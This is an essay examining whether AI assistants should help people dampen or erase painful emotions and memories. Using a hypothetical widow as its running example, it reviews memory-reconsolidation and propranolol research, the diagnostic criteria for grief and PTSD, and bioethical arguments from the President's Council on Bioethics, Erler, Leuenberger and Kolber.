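# Should AI assistants help people remove painful emotions and memories?

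## What it means to edit a feeling or a memory

Editing a feeling or a memory means deliberately changing how an event makes a person feel or what the person remembers of it. People have long sought this from friends, priests, therapists, alcohol and sleeping pills. Some now ask AI assistants, which are general-purpose chatbots that answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed discussions on Reddit and found people talking to chatbots about loneliness, distress and the meaning of life, partly because a chatbot is always available, does not judge and expects nothing back. Reddit posters may not resemble other users, so the study shows that people do this but not how common it is.

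Suppose a woman whose husband died of cancer two months ago writes to an assistant late one evening: "Help me stop feeling this." She might want to get through the night, to stop believing that she failed him, or to avoid the hospital and everything that reminds her of it. She might want to remember his last hours without feeling sick, or to forget them entirely. Her message could mean any of these, and each calls for different help and has different downsides.

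### The kinds of editing

The psychologist James Gross sorts ways of regulating emotion by when they act. A person can choose or change a situation, direct attention elsewhere, reinterpret what is happening, or work on the emotional response once it arises. *Controlling unwanted memories* (Bachfischer and Harris, 2025) extends his scheme to upsetting but non-traumatic memories, and it fits the widow's request fairly well.

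Someone who only wants to feel less distress tonight can ease the emotional response with a walk, slow breathing or a dull television programme. This doesn't change the person's memories or view of the past. Hiding the feeling is a poor substitute. When Gross asked people to hide their reactions to a disgusting film, they felt no less disgust and their bodies showed more signs of stress.

*Reappraisal* means changing a feeling by reinterpreting the event that caused it. The widow slept through her husband's last hour and thinks she deserted him. She might reappraise this by considering that she had sat up for three nights and that he was unconscious. She could also take distance by asking how she will feel about that hour in ten years. Bachfischer and Harris report that another way of taking distance, picturing a memory through an observer's eyes, eased sadness and anger but not shame, which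 it may even sharpen, since shame already involves seeing oneself as others might. A new interpretation can also be less accurate than the old one, and feeling relieved doesn't show that it is accurate.

*Avoidance* means keeping away from reminders, thoughts or feelings connected with a loss or trauma. The widow drives the long way to work to avoid passing the hospital. But reminders are everywhere. In diary studies by the psychologist Dorthe Berntsen, 93% of 700 involuntary memories had an identifiable trigger, often an everyday object, place or phrase. Avoiding the thought itself has a small, temporary effect. In two experiments that Bachfischer and Harris review, volunteers practised keeping particular personal memories out of mind, and their later recall of the details fell by about 8% and 11%. Months afterwards the effect had gone, and the people who had been worst at suppressing now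 remembered more about the memories they had tried to shut out.

*Memory dampening* weakens a memory's emotional force but leaves its factual content. The widow can still tell her sister who was in the room and what her husband said, without shaking. *Memory erasure* removes the factual content, so she no longer recalls the event. She would know from the death certificate that he died on a Tuesday, but she would not remember what he said to her that night.

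Bachfischer and Harris favour easing everyday bad memories over forgetting them, because such memories sustain a person's sense of self, give people something to share and warn them what to avoid. Patients may agree. A 2016 study, *Effects of Propranolol, a β-noradrenergic Antagonist, on Memory Consolidation and Reconsolidation*, asserts that most patients want their memories to stop hurting but do not want them erased. This is a closing remark in a paper about mice, however, so patients would still need to be asked.

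### How the brain stores an emotional memory, and stores it again

Dampening a memory makes sense only if its emotional pain can be reduced while the facts are kept. Research on how memories form provides some evidence that this is possible.

The brain first encodes an event as a new memory, then stabilises that memory for long-term storage over the next several hours. This second step is called *consolidation*, and strong emotion makes it more effective. An arousing event releases noradrenaline, a chemical messenger of the stress response, in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that is central to learning fear. The amygdala then stimulates other regions, including the hippocampus, which people need to remember episodes of their lives. *Interfering With Contextual Fear Memories by Post-reactivation Administration of Propranolol in Mice* cites many experiments in which noradrenaline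 given around the time of fear learning strengthened the later memory, and drugs that block noradrenaline weakened it.

For most of the twentieth century, scientists thought that a memory was fixed once consolidated. *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* (Kindt, 2018) describes the experiment that did most to unsettle this view. In 2000, Karim Nader and colleagues reminded rats of something they had learned to fear, then infused the amygdala with a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. The rats were as afraid as before four hours later, but most of the fear had gone after a day. When the researchers gave the drug six hours after the reminder, it had no effect. This suggests that the reminder made the stored memory changeable for a time, and that the brain needed new proteins to store it again, a process called *reconsolidation*.

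Recalling a memory does not always reopen it. In Kindt's experiments with people, the reminder had to contain something relevant and unexpected. If it differed too much from what the person had learned, the person learned something new and the old memory stayed intact. So a widow who goes over the same night with a chatbot for the tenth time is not necessarily reopening the memory in this sense.

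Kindt's group also produced the clearest case of a fear response weakening while the factual memory remained. Volunteers learned that a certain picture predicted an electric shock. Around the time of a later reminder, they took 40 milligrams of propranolol, a common drug that blocks some of noradrenaline's effects. At the next test, the picture no longer made them startle, but they still rated a shock as likely to follow it. Kindt calls the drug "amnestic" and the goal "therapeutic forgetting". These terms mislead lay readers, because the drug dampened the memory but the volunteers had forgotten nothing they could report. She attributes the effect to propranolol acting on the amygdala, where it disrupts the restorage of the fear response.

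It is uncertain how widely this applies. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* tried to repeat a key experiment from Kindt's group and found no effect of propranolol. That result supports only limited conclusions, because at the start of the later memory test volunteers in every group reacted about as strongly to a safe signal as to the feared one. According to *Is Reconsolidation a General Property of Memory?*, researchers still dispute whether factual memories reconsolidate at all, so the case for erasing memories is weaker than the case for dampening them. Fear of a shock in a laboratory is also very different from grief for a spouse. The widow would still come home to an empty house even if her memory of the last night in hospital lost all its emotional force, so a drug or a conversation could not remove her pain by targeting one memory.

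### Grief, prolonged grief disorder and PTSD

Grief is the response to losing someone or something central to one's life. It commonly brings sadness, guilt, anger, anxiety or numbness. *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) stresses that grief is also something people do. The paper adopts the dual-process model, in which a grieving person moves back and forth between facing the loss and rebuilding a life, and getting stuck in either raises the risk of lasting trouble. On this model, taking an evening off from grief can be part of grieving.

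Most bereaved people adapt without professional help (Treml, Linde and colleagues, 2024, *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*). For the minority who do not, the two main diagnostic manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, now include *prolonged grief disorder*. The diagnosis covers intense, disabling grief that lasts well beyond the usual period after a death, though the two manuals set different criteria for it.

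| | DSM-5-TR | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | At least 12 months since the death; core and accompanying symptoms nearly every day for at least the last month | Grief lasting an atypically long time, at least 6 months |
| Core symptom | Intense yearning for the dead person, preoccupation with thoughts or memories of them, or both | Persistent, pervasive longing or preoccupation |
| Accompanying symptoms | At least three of eight: feeling that part of oneself has died; disbelief; avoiding reminders that the person is dead; intense emotional pain; difficulty returning to ordinary life; numbness; feeling that life is meaningless; intense loneliness | Intense emotional pain, with examples and no required number: sadness, guilt, anger, denial, blame, difficulty accepting the death, feeling one has lost part of oneself, inability to feel positive mood, numbness, difficulty with social or other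 activities |
| Effect on life | Significant distress or impairment | Significant impairment |
| Social norms | Grief clearly exceeds what the person's culture, religion and setting would lead one to expect | Same |

The DSM-5-TR also requires that no other disorder explain the symptoms better. It shortens the wait to six months for children and adolescents, according to *Prolonged Grief Disorder*, a public guide from the American Psychiatric Association. The guide estimates that the disorder affects 4% to 15% of bereaved adults.

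For some people, a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder depends on the manual. Treml and colleagues gave a symptom questionnaire to 1,062 bereaved people in Germany. Of these, 4.7% probably had the disorder under the DSM-5-TR criteria and 5.4% under the ICD-11 criteria. Of the 66 people who met at least one set of criteria, 25 met only one. The widow meets neither, however badly she feels, because both require more than two months to have passed since the death.

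*Post-traumatic stress disorder* (PTSD) is a lasting disorder after trauma. The National Institute of Mental Health's *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* gives the American rule for adults. For more than a month, and badly enough to disrupt daily life, the person must have:

- at least one symptom of re-experiencing the event, such as flashbacks or recurring dreams;
- at least one of avoidance, whether of places and objects or of thoughts and feelings;
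- at least two of arousal, such as being easily startled, sleeping badly or having angry outbursts;
- at least two affecting thought and mood, such as exaggerated blame, loss of interest or difficulty feeling happiness.

The ICD-11 definition of PTSD is narrower and focuses on re-experiencing, avoidance and a constant watch for danger (Burback, Brémault-Phillips and colleagues, 2024, *Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*).

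For a diagnosis of PTSD, the DSM-5 also requires an event involving actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, which the person may have suffered, witnessed or learned about. News of a relative's death counts only if the death was violent or accidental, according to Brewin, Atwoli and colleagues (2025), in *Post-traumatic stress disorder*. News of a relative's death in a car crash would qualify, for example, but news of a death from cancer would not.

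Some of what the widow might ask for appears in these lists as a symptom. Both American definitions include avoidance, and the Pan American Health Organization's *Post-traumatic stress disorder* warns that it can worsen re-experiencing over time and so prolong PTSD. Forgetting can be a symptom too, since trouble remembering key features of the event counts toward a PTSD diagnosis. An assistant that plans her a route around the hospital may make her week bearable or help a disorder take hold, and her request would look the same in either case.

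### What an assistant can do

An AI assistant cannot act on the brain directly. It cannot give a drug or block the restorage of a memory. Its influence runs through conversation, records and advice, which still leaves it a good deal to work with:

- It can talk a person into another view of what happened. Huang and colleagues found chatbots validating users' feelings and prompting them to reflect, and either can shift an interpretation, for better or worse.
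- It can plan avoidance, by muting accounts or rerouting a commute. It can equally plan exposure, the gradual and safe return to what a person fears, which therapists use to treat PTSD.
- It can alter photographs and records: cut a face out of a picture, archive years of messages, rewrite a diary entry.
- It can explain treatments and help someone find a therapist. It can also say where medicine has little to offer. American regulators have approved two antidepressants for PTSD, while no drug yet treats the specific symptoms of grief. Singer, in *Naltrexone*, sets out a trial of one candidate, a drug that reduces opioid cravings and might reduce yearning for the dead.
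- It can imitate a dead person from their messages and recordings, as a *griefbot*, a chatbot built for that purpose, does.

Words and pictures can change memories. Bachfischer and Harris describe an experiment in which people looked again at photographs from their own museum visit and then saw photographs from a different tour. Later they were more likely to "recognise" scenes they had never encountered. In another experiment, an unpleasant memory felt less intense after people told it to a listener who responded, and more intense after they told it to one who didn't. Both experiments came before any test of these effects with an AI assistant, but they make it hard to assume that a long conversation about a death, or an edited photo album, is harmless.

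People disagree about whether an assistant should use these powers when someone asks, and their answers fall into three broad positions. Some think painful memories and feelings are usually worth keeping, because they tie people to what happened and to who they are, so an assistant should be slow to help remove them. Others think the choice belongs to the person who has them, and an assistant should help anyone who understands what they are asking for. A third group thinks an assistant should help people get treatment for illness, such as PTSD or prolonged grief disorder, and leave ordinary sorrow alone.

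## The case for keeping painful memories and feelings

The best-known argument for keeping painful memories is in *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, a group of scholars and doctors who advised President George W. Bush. The council was thinking of drugs, above all propranolol, which researchers had begun giving to accident victims in emergency rooms in the hope of preventing PTSD. But most of the report's arguments concern what people lose when a painful memory stops hurting, so they would apply just as well if a conversation with an AI assistant had eased the pain.

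The council accepted that some memories ruin lives, and it expected new drugs to be "a great boon" to people with such memories. It worried more about everyone else who might want the drugs.

Its central example comes from Shakespeare's *Macbeth*. Lady Macbeth has spurred her husband to murder King Duncan, and her guilt is driving her mad. Macbeth asks a doctor to "pluck from the memory a rooted sorrow", and the doctor answers that the patient must do this for herself. The council thought medicine might soon be able to do what Macbeth asked, and it questioned whether anyone should want that.

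### The council's five worries

The council feared that people would avoid the work of coping. It quoted the psychologist Daniel Schacter, who holds that people must face intrusive memories and work through them before the memories stop troubling them. Schacter thought a drug could help by making the memory bearable, but could also remove the distress that would have made the person deal with it, causing more trouble later. The council added that nobody can tell just after a terrible event whether the memory will haunt a person for life or whether the person will eventually find something of value in it.

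The council also doubted that someone a drug had cured of torment would be the same person as before. If Lady Macbeth took such a drug, she would still be a murderer, but her conscience would no longer torment her.

The council also thought a life in which drugs dull painful memories would be less genuine. Suppose a man sees a shocking murder and takes a drug so that the memory won't haunt him. Years later he says, "Yes, I was there. But it wasn't so terrible." The council argued that people judge what an event meant partly by how they feel when they remember it, so a man who remembers a murder calmly may come to think of murder as tolerable. It called such happiness fraudulent because it no longer depends on what a person has done or lived through.

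Another argument is that people sometimes have a duty to remember. The council asked what would happen if many Holocaust survivors dulled their memories. It said that nobody should force survivors to suffer for the benefit of others, but also that communities must remember certain events, and that this burden falls unfairly on those who were there. It thought wrongdoers had to remember too, since people who forget what they did cannot answer for it or be forgiven. *"Better" Memories?* (2003), a staff paper written for the council's discussions, distinguishes forgiving a wrong after facing it soberly from "forgiving" it because a drug has made it seem less serious.

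Lastly, the council worried that people would harden to the pain of others. Someone who remembers being humiliated or losing a loved one can sympathise with others who go through the same thing. The council suspected that people who numbed their own sorrows would care less about cruelty and might also feel less joy. It imagined soldiers taking a drug after killing and before killing again. It also feared that friends and neighbours would feel excused from keeping a sufferer company if a pill were available.

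In *Session 4* (2003), a transcript of one of the council's meetings, a doctor named Dan Foster recalls lying to his employer when he was about sixteen. He had a date on a Saturday, so he invented a brother who was coming home from military service. The employer found out and told him, kindly, that he was disappointed. Decades later the memory still hurt, and it came back whenever Foster felt tempted to lie. He did not want to lose it. This is one man's account of himself, but many people have a memory like it, and if Foster's stopped hurting, he would lose something that discourages him from lying.

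Lawler (2004), writing about the report in *The New Atlantis*, thought that control over mood mattered more than control over memory, because people need not fear a memory that cannot make them feel bad. His point applies to AI assistants, which can do far more to change someone's mood on a given evening than to alter a stored memory.

### Whether relief gets in the way of coping

The most direct reply to the council is *Propranolol and the Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, by the bioethicists Henry, Fishman and Youngner (2007). They complain that the council built its case on imagined futures it had itself called speculative, and that it offered little evidence that relief prevents people from coping.

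In the early 1970s, Youngner saw strict psychoanalysts make a similar argument against antidepressants for severely depressed patients. They said the drugs would stop patients from working through their underlying problems. Clinicians then learned that psychotherapy is almost impossible with someone that depressed, and that patients often began to work on their problems once a drug had relieved the worst of the depression. Henry and colleagues suspect that the same is true of PTSD, because its memories are often too powerful to work through, but they would rely on studies to find out.

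Henry and colleagues also point out that tens of millions of people have taken propranolol for their hearts or blood pressure, and that no severe memory problems have come to light. This is only partly reassuring, because those patients were not taking the drug to change how they remembered a trauma, and the researchers admit that nobody had studied the patients' memories systematically.

Henry and colleagues are closer to Schacter on ordinary grief, where they say that talking and thinking about painful memories over time clearly helps. So their reply applies best to people whose memories are too strong to face, and less to someone who could face a memory with some company but would prefer not to.

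In the council's transcript, Paul McHugh, a psychiatrist on the council, said he would gladly treat a patient's sleeplessness or anxiety, and would make a memory hurt less if he could, but he wanted the patient to keep the gist of what had happened. He also described help that eased pain and left the memory whole. After the fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil rig, rescue workers had to bring out the bodies. McHugh said that some worked without support, while psychiatrists stayed with others and kept reminding them how much the work meant to the families. The workers with support, he said, managed the experience. This is weak evidence, because McHugh was speaking from memory in a meeting, but he was describing reappraisal, which an assistant can offer.

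### Meilaender on life as an unfinished story

Gilbert Meilaender, another member of the council, gave the position its most careful philosophical defence in his First Things essay *Why Remember?*. He considers hard cases, such as rescue workers coming out of the rubble of the World Trade Center and a mother who has seen her young child murdered, and asks why they should not immediately take a drug to spare themselves the pain.

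Meilaender answers that a human life is a story that the person living it only partly writes. People know their earliest years mainly from what others tell them, and they do not control the stories others go on telling about them. Above all, the meaning of any moment depends on the whole life, which nobody can see while living it. A person who decides that a memory is better gone is therefore claiming knowledge that nobody has. Meilaender thinks people should try, with help from others, to fit the painful event into a larger story that gives it a new meaning.

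One of Meilaender's examples is the son of Martin Bormann, Hitler's private secretary. The son entered a monastery in 1957. He chose how to respond to having Bormann as his father, and Meilaender suspects that forgetting who his father was would have made him less of a person.

When the council discussed the essay, its chairman, Leon Kass, played devil's advocate and asked why doctors who give painkillers for the body should not also offer "analgesia for the memory." The philosopher Michael Sandel said that memory selects and shapes events even without drugs, and he saw no reason why the version a person happens to end up with should be the truest. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga pointed out that memories change each time people recall them, so there is no perfect original to protect. Meilaender granted that nobody remembers perfectly, but replied that people can still try to remember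 truthfully, and that they are not doing so if they remove whatever hurts.

That is a good answer to Sandel and Gazzaniga, because an honest witness with a poor memory is very different from one who decides to leave out the awkward parts. But if nobody can know what a memory will come to mean, as Meilaender argues, then nobody can know that it will come to mean anything good. His argument is strongest as advice to wait. The widow from the previous section, two months after her husband's death, has good reason not to do anything permanent to her memory of his last night. Someone who has lived with a painful memory for thirty years, and has tried everything Meilaender recommends, has much less reason to keep waiting.

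Kass also asked about people who have no faith, no stoic strength and no community to help them. Meilaender accepted that such people might exist but refused to base a general attitude on them, because doing so would release everyone else from the duty to be their community. This is a reasonable view of what society should do, but it is not much help to someone who is lonely now.

### Whether Lady Macbeth would become someone else

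The council's worry about identity is the easiest of the five to misunderstand, partly because the council did not define the word, which has two senses here. The philosopher David DeGrazia criticized the council for this omission, and Erler (2010) takes up his criticism in *Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?*

*Numerical identity* is being the same individual at different times. A woman of seventy is numerically identical to the girl she was at seven, however much she has changed. *Narrative identity* is a person's sense of who they are, as expressed in the story they tell about their life. The philosopher Marya Schechtman, whose work Erler draws on, ties it to the question of which actions, experiences, values and traits are truly a person's own.

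If the council meant that forgetting can make someone a numerically different person, it was wrong. People do not stop existing when they forget something, even something very important. Lady Macbeth would still be the same person if she forgot the murder. If she became a different person, nobody could blame that person for Duncan's death, which is the opposite of what the council wanted to say.

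If the claim that the widow would change refers to her narrative identity, it is correct, but it still has to show that the change would be bad. Erler observes that a thoroughly corrupt person who reforms also changes their narrative identity, and people admire this. Grief has already changed the widow's narrative identity, because she is no longer someone's wife, and it will change again if she recovers.

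This criticism does not answer a narrower worry, that some changes to a person's story make it false or stop the person from responding to something that deserves a response. Lady Macbeth's cure is wrong because it does one of these things, not simply because it changes her. The council came close to this point when it wrote of people giving up their "truthful identities".

### Erler's true self

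Erler rebuilds the argument on this basis. He uses "true self" to mean the central features of a person's narrative identity: the personality, dispositions, tastes, self-image and commitments that shape their life. The true self can change. It is also distinct from the person they would like to be, so someone with a bad temper who wishes to be calm is still bad-tempered.

Erler defines authenticity as being faithful to one's true self when that is valuable in itself. He thinks editing memories can make a life inauthentic by leaving the person with false beliefs about their past, or by weakening their disposition to respond to an event in a way they have reason to.

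His most interesting case is a woman called Liz. Girls at her school shut her out and bullied her. She now has a good career and a happy family, but she still resents those classmates, who have never apologised, and she avoids reunions. Her resentment is not an illness and does not disrupt her life. Liz envies her friend Sonya, who suffered similar treatment, shrugged it off and gets on well with everyone. Liz dampens her own memories, finds that she can forgive the bullies without an apology, gets in touch with some of them and feels better.

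Erler thinks that Liz has lost something, even though she has not deceived herself about what happened and he considers both her resentment and Sonya's easy forgiveness reasonable. In his view, withholding forgiveness from people who hurt her badly and are not sorry was Liz's own way of responding, and she gave it up without a good enough reason. He would tell her that she is fully entitled to her resentment.

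Erler compares his account with two others. On the "wholeheartedness" account, which philosophers associate with Harry Frankfurt, people are authentic when they act on desires they endorse without reservation. On the existentialist account, which Erler takes from DeGrazia, they are authentic when they shape their lives through honest and autonomous choices. The table gives Erler's view of what each account implies, assuming everyone chooses freely and has no doubts. Carl is a violent criminal who erases his memories of being abused and of his own worst crimes in exchange for parole.

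| Does editing make this person's life inauthentic? | Wholeheartedness | Existentialist | Erler's true self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lady Macbeth erases the murder | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lady Macbeth dampens her guilt | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Carl erases his abuse and his crimes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Liz dampens her memories of bullying | No | No | Yes |

Erler's account is the only one that reaches its conclusion about Liz, and her case is also where it is most open to doubt. He allows that a commitment to an ideal can belong to the true self if it shapes someone's life. Suppose Liz had spent ten years trying to let go of her resentment. Her resentment and her effort to overcome it would then both be part of her true self, and she could not be faithful to both. To say which she should follow, Erler would have to judge which is more valuable, and he cannot do that using only the idea of a true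 self. People who think resentment is a burden will favour the effort to overcome it.

Erler argues that authenticity gives people a moral reason not to edit their memories, but that other reasons can outweigh it. He thinks it would be too harsh to say that trauma survivors have a duty to keep their memories, and he opposes a ban. He suggests that doctors might refuse or discourage requests like Liz's. Erler (2022) takes a softer position in a later paper, *Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness*. He largely accepts that other considerations can outweigh the value of living truthfully, even when the person is not ill, and concludes that erasing a memory is often less than ideal but not forbidden.

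Erler's objection in the earlier paper is not specific to drugs. He would object in the same way if Liz dulled her memories by repeating positive mantras every day, without any appeal to her reason. But he does not object to her finding a new meaning in what happened, for instance by seeing herself as a survivor who overcame great hardship. On his view, an AI assistant would respect Liz's true self if it gave her a reason to see her school years differently, but not if it soothed her every night until she stopped caring.

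### Finding a self or making one

Two older ideas of what it means to be oneself underlie these disagreements. Leuenberger (2022), in *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, calls them self-discovery and self-creation. On the self-discovery view, people live authentically by finding their true self and living up to it. On the self-creation view, people make themselves through free choices, and they live authentically when they stop letting social expectations or a supposed inner essence decide for them.

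Leuenberger finds problems with both the self-discovery and self-creation views. Self-discovery assumes that each person has a deep essence that outside influences never touch, but there is little evidence for this. It also seems to imply that a thoroughly bad person should stay bad, though Erler avoids this problem because he counts faithfulness to oneself only where it is valuable. Self-creation relies on a radically free choice that may not exist. *Erasing traumatic memories* raises a doubt about both views, arguing that cognitive science may be undermining the everyday picture of people as conscious, rational agents with a stable centre.

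Leuenberger combines the two. She thinks an authentic person has a coherent life story that fits the facts, and acts in ways that make it reasonably clear who they are. People discover the facts but have some freedom in how they interpret them. On her account, how a change comes about and whether it fits into the story matter much more than which traits survive.

She therefore treats erasure and dampening differently. People who erase an important memory may no longer understand why they care about certain things, and they cannot challenge what others say about the event. If the widow erased her memory of her husband's last night and his brother later accused her of deserting him, she could not answer from memory that she had sat up for three nights before she fell asleep.

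Dampening a memory is less of a threat, but Leuenberger warns that it could work in several ways. A person might keep the facts but lose the vivid mental picture, which she thinks would probably leave authenticity intact. Or the memory might no longer feel like their own. She describes a man known as R.B. who, after an accident, could picture himself studying with friends but felt as if someone else had described the scene to him. Either kind of dampening might reduce distress, but she argues that the difference matters for authenticity.

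Suppose Liz asked an assistant to help her stop resenting the bullies. An assistant guided by self-discovery would ask whether the resentment is a reasonable part of who she is, and it might encourage her to keep it. One guided by self-creation would help, provided the choice was really hers and nobody had to pretend the bullying never happened. One guided by Leuenberger's view would help Liz change in a way she could later explain to herself, for example by saying that she was angry for twenty years and then decided that was long enough. An assistant guided by any of the three would object to telling her falsely that the girls had only been joking.

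The views mostly agree about falsehood, so an assistant could reject a false story without choosing between them. They disagree about dampening, and the idea of authenticity may be too loose to settle requests that don't involve falsehood. In *Optogenetic memory modification and the many facets of authenticity*, Erler now argues for a "radically pluralistic" understanding of authenticity.

### Whether moral understanding needs the feeling

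The objection from truthfulness is weak against dampening, because the person still knows all the facts. An argument by the philosopher Elisa Hurley does apply. She holds that separating a memory from its emotion reduces a person's moral understanding. On this view, anger, guilt and horror are part of how people grasp that something was wrong and how wrong it was. Someone without these feelings might still be able to state that the act was wrong, but they would have lost some of their sense of what that means. The council's calm witness to a murder is an example, because he remembers everything but no longer sees how bad it was.

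This argument has some merit, because people who describe a cruelty in a flat voice often seem not to have taken it in. But there are several objections to the argument.

Moral judgement does not depend on a single memory. A judge can know that a murder was terrible without having been there, and a witness has a lifetime of other beliefs about murder to draw on. The volunteers in Kindt's propranolol experiments still expected a shock after their fear had faded, though expecting a shock is much simpler than understanding why an act was wrong.

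It is also doubtful that dampening would remove the moral feelings. Erler thinks that even if a treatment removed a traumatic or phobic response, the person's conscience and knowledge of what happened would often be enough to bring back guilt or embarrassment. If he is right, Lady Macbeth might sleep better after the treatment but still feel guilty.

Strong feelings can also mislead. McHugh told the council about depressed patients who fixate on one lie they told long ago and conclude that they are fundamentally liars. When he treats the depression, they again see the lie as just an embarrassing episode. These patients understand their past better when their feelings are less intense. The council also said that people can remember with too much emotion as well as too little.

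Henry and colleagues reply to the related worry that wrongdoers would use drugs to silence their consciences. They doubt that most truly evil people have much conscience to silence, and they ask whether Hitler and Stalin lay awake at night. This reply overlooks the council's own example, Lady Macbeth, whose guilt disturbs her sleep, as it does for plenty of ordinary people who have done something terrible.

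Their better question is who decides which deeds are shameful. They imagine a teenager who is ashamed of his homosexual fantasies and ask whether a psychiatrist may ease that shame. The council's argument depends on the difference between deserved and undeserved guilt, but the council never says how to tell them apart. Lady Macbeth's guilt is deserved, while the widow feels guilty for deserting her husband, which she did not do. Neither Hurley's argument nor the council's gives her a reason to keep that guilt. Whether her sorrow fits her loss is a separate question.

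### What people owe to victims and to the dead

A duty to remember is more plausible for wrongdoers than for survivors, because wrongdoers bring it on themselves. Erler argues that Carl owes it to the man he shot to remember shooting him, and that Lady Macbeth's suffering does not excuse her from living truthfully. He thinks she may escape her guilt only by repenting, and perhaps by turning herself in. Meilaender adds that people who forget evil also forget that they are capable of it.

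The usual argument for survivors keeping their painful memories is that other people need them to remember. If victims of bullying or abuse erased what had happened to them, fewer of them would campaign against it, and society might come to think it less harmful. Courts would also lose witnesses, although the legal scholar Adam Kolber defends a "freedom of memory" even in such cases. These losses would be real, but survivors did nothing to deserve the burden of preventing them, and it is hard to see why it should fall on the people who have already suffered most. Neither the council nor Erler goes so far as to say that survivors must remember.

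Henry and colleagues say the council's Holocaust example trivialises the Holocaust and insults survivors by suggesting that a drug could easily erase such an event. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it does not answer the argument. If no drug could do this, the danger is remote, but survivors might still have a duty to bear witness.

A better reply is that a duty to remember mostly concerns facts. A survivor who can describe a camp accurately without nightmares afterwards is still a witness, and may be more able to speak. Other people can help preserve the facts by listening, recording and teaching. So the duty is a strong reason not to erase a memory that nobody else holds, but a much weaker reason not to dampen the pain of a memory. Extending the duty to the pain itself would require an argument like Hurley's.

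Meilaender argues that a person's life exists partly in the stories that others tell, and that telling those stories fully and truthfully is a matter of justice. He is writing about people who suffered evil, but his argument also extends to the widow's husband. The dead depend on others even more than living victims do, because they can no longer tell anyone about themselves. The widow may be the only person who heard what her husband said on his last night. That gives her a reason to keep the memory, but not to keep feeling sick whenever she thinks of it. If she told her sister what he said, or wrote it down, erasing the memory would take less away from him, but she would still lose it.

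## The case for letting people choose

Someone could accept every argument for keeping painful memories and still think the widow should be the one to weigh them. Kolber (2006), a law professor, defends this view at length in *Therapeutic Forgetting*. He asks what the state may forbid, which is a narrower question than what a good friend or assistant should do.

He begins with two people who had read about memory-dampening drugs. One was a mother whose two teenage sons had died, hours apart, after a speeding patrol car hit their car. She wanted to keep every detail of that night, for the manslaughter trial and for her own sake, and she would not risk any good memories of the boys to lose the bad ones. The other had lived with several traumas for almost fourteen years and would have taken such a drug. A ban would not affect the mother, who would refuse the drug anyway, but it would leave the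 other person in pain.

### Why Kolber opposes a ban

Kolber considers whether the five worries raised by the President's Council could justify a ban, though the Council never proposed one. Three of them, which he calls prudential, are that people who take the drug may fail to learn to cope, lose their identity or live less genuinely. The other two, about the duty to remember and becoming hardened to others' pain, involve other people, and he thinks they are better grounds for a law.

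Part of his reasoning is that it is odd to owe something to oneself. Just as the widow's sister could let her off a debt, the widow could let herself off a duty to herself to remember, so it is hard to see what that duty would amount to. He acknowledges that philosophers dispute this. But even people who believe in duties to oneself would need a further argument for having the state enforce them. Forbidding the drug for the widow's own good would be *paternalism*, which means overriding or steering people's choices for their own benefit. Paternalism is usually easier to accept when it serves values the person already holds, and many people don't share the council's idea of a genuine life.

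Kolber also finds the three prudential worries weak in themselves. Suppose a man takes ten years to come to terms with something when a drug could have helped him do it in two. Some people would call him heroic and others obstinate. And some experiences offer very little to come to terms with. After a plane crashed in San Diego in 1978, desk clerks and baggage handlers had to collect the bodies, and many were too distraught to return to work. Kolber doesn't see why they should have to make something meaningful of the experience. As for genuineness, a traumatised person who panics at harmless things is already out of touch with reality, and a drug might bring them closer to it.

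The comparison of ten years with two holds only if both lead to the same outcome, and the council doubted that they would. Kolber replies that a difference in outcome would be a fault in a particular drug, not a reason to reject dampening in general. That is a fair argument against a general ban, but it is less help to the widow, who has to choose among the imperfect methods that exist.

Kolber's best-known argument imagines a world called Dearth, whose inhabitants are like humans except that traumatic memories trouble them less. Someone there invents a pill that makes such memories as vivid and lasting as ours. Most people would agree that nobody should force a Dearthling to take it. Kolber concludes that a human should be free to take a pill that prevents the same suffering, because the only difference is whether the suffering comes from taking a pill or from not taking one. Even among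 humans, one sibling may recover quickly from an event that gives another PTSD, so neither can tell from "human nature" how much they should suffer.

Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu similarly argue in *Should We Be Erasing Memories?* that it would be a remarkable coincidence if everyone already remembered exactly the right amount. They conclude that anyone who thinks accurate memory matters should also want to help people who forget too easily.

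Dearth is a good argument against treating the usual amount of pain as the right amount. It doesn't show that less pain would be better, and Kolber allows that the pill might give Dearthlings richer lives. It also leaves out the harm of changing partway through life. A Dearthling has built a life around mild memories, while the widow would be altering a memory that already affects how she sees her marriage.

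Kolber partly concedes the two worries about other people. He agrees that people can have duties to remember. But he thinks a ban would defeat the purpose when a memory is a tribute to someone, because a memory is not much of a tribute if a person keeps it only because they can't get rid of it. He adds in a footnote that people sometimes come to value a memory later, and erasing it early would prevent this.

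He also imagines a man who would have become a civil rights leader but dampens his memories of childhood injustice and lives in obscurity. The loss to society could be enormous. Still, few people would withhold antidepressants from a tormented painter for the sake of the paintings, and doctors treat soldiers' wounds even though this may make war seem less terrible.

### What freedom of memory protects

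Kolber proposes a "freedom of memory", by which he means a group of rights that he expects courts and legislators to work out as the technology develops. It might include the rights to:

- dampen one's own memories;
- strengthen them, or one's ability to remember;
- keep them private, or offer evidence of them in court;
- be free from forced dampening, forced strengthening and the secret planting of false memories.

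The last of these is easy to overlook in an argument about letting people do as they like. Kolber ended a 2011 essay in *Nature* with an example, which Neuroskeptic retells in *The Ethics of Forgetfulness Drugs*. A woman was having a biopsy under local anaesthetic when a pathologist, who thought she was unconscious, announced a bleak prognosis over the intercom. She screamed, "Oh my God. My kids!" An anaesthetist quickly injected her with a sedative, and she woke with no memory of the news. The anaesthetist may well have been kind, but nobody had asked the woman whether she wanted to forget. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant that quietly steered the widow towards a gentler version of her husband's last night would violate her freedom of memory, even if she felt better afterwards.

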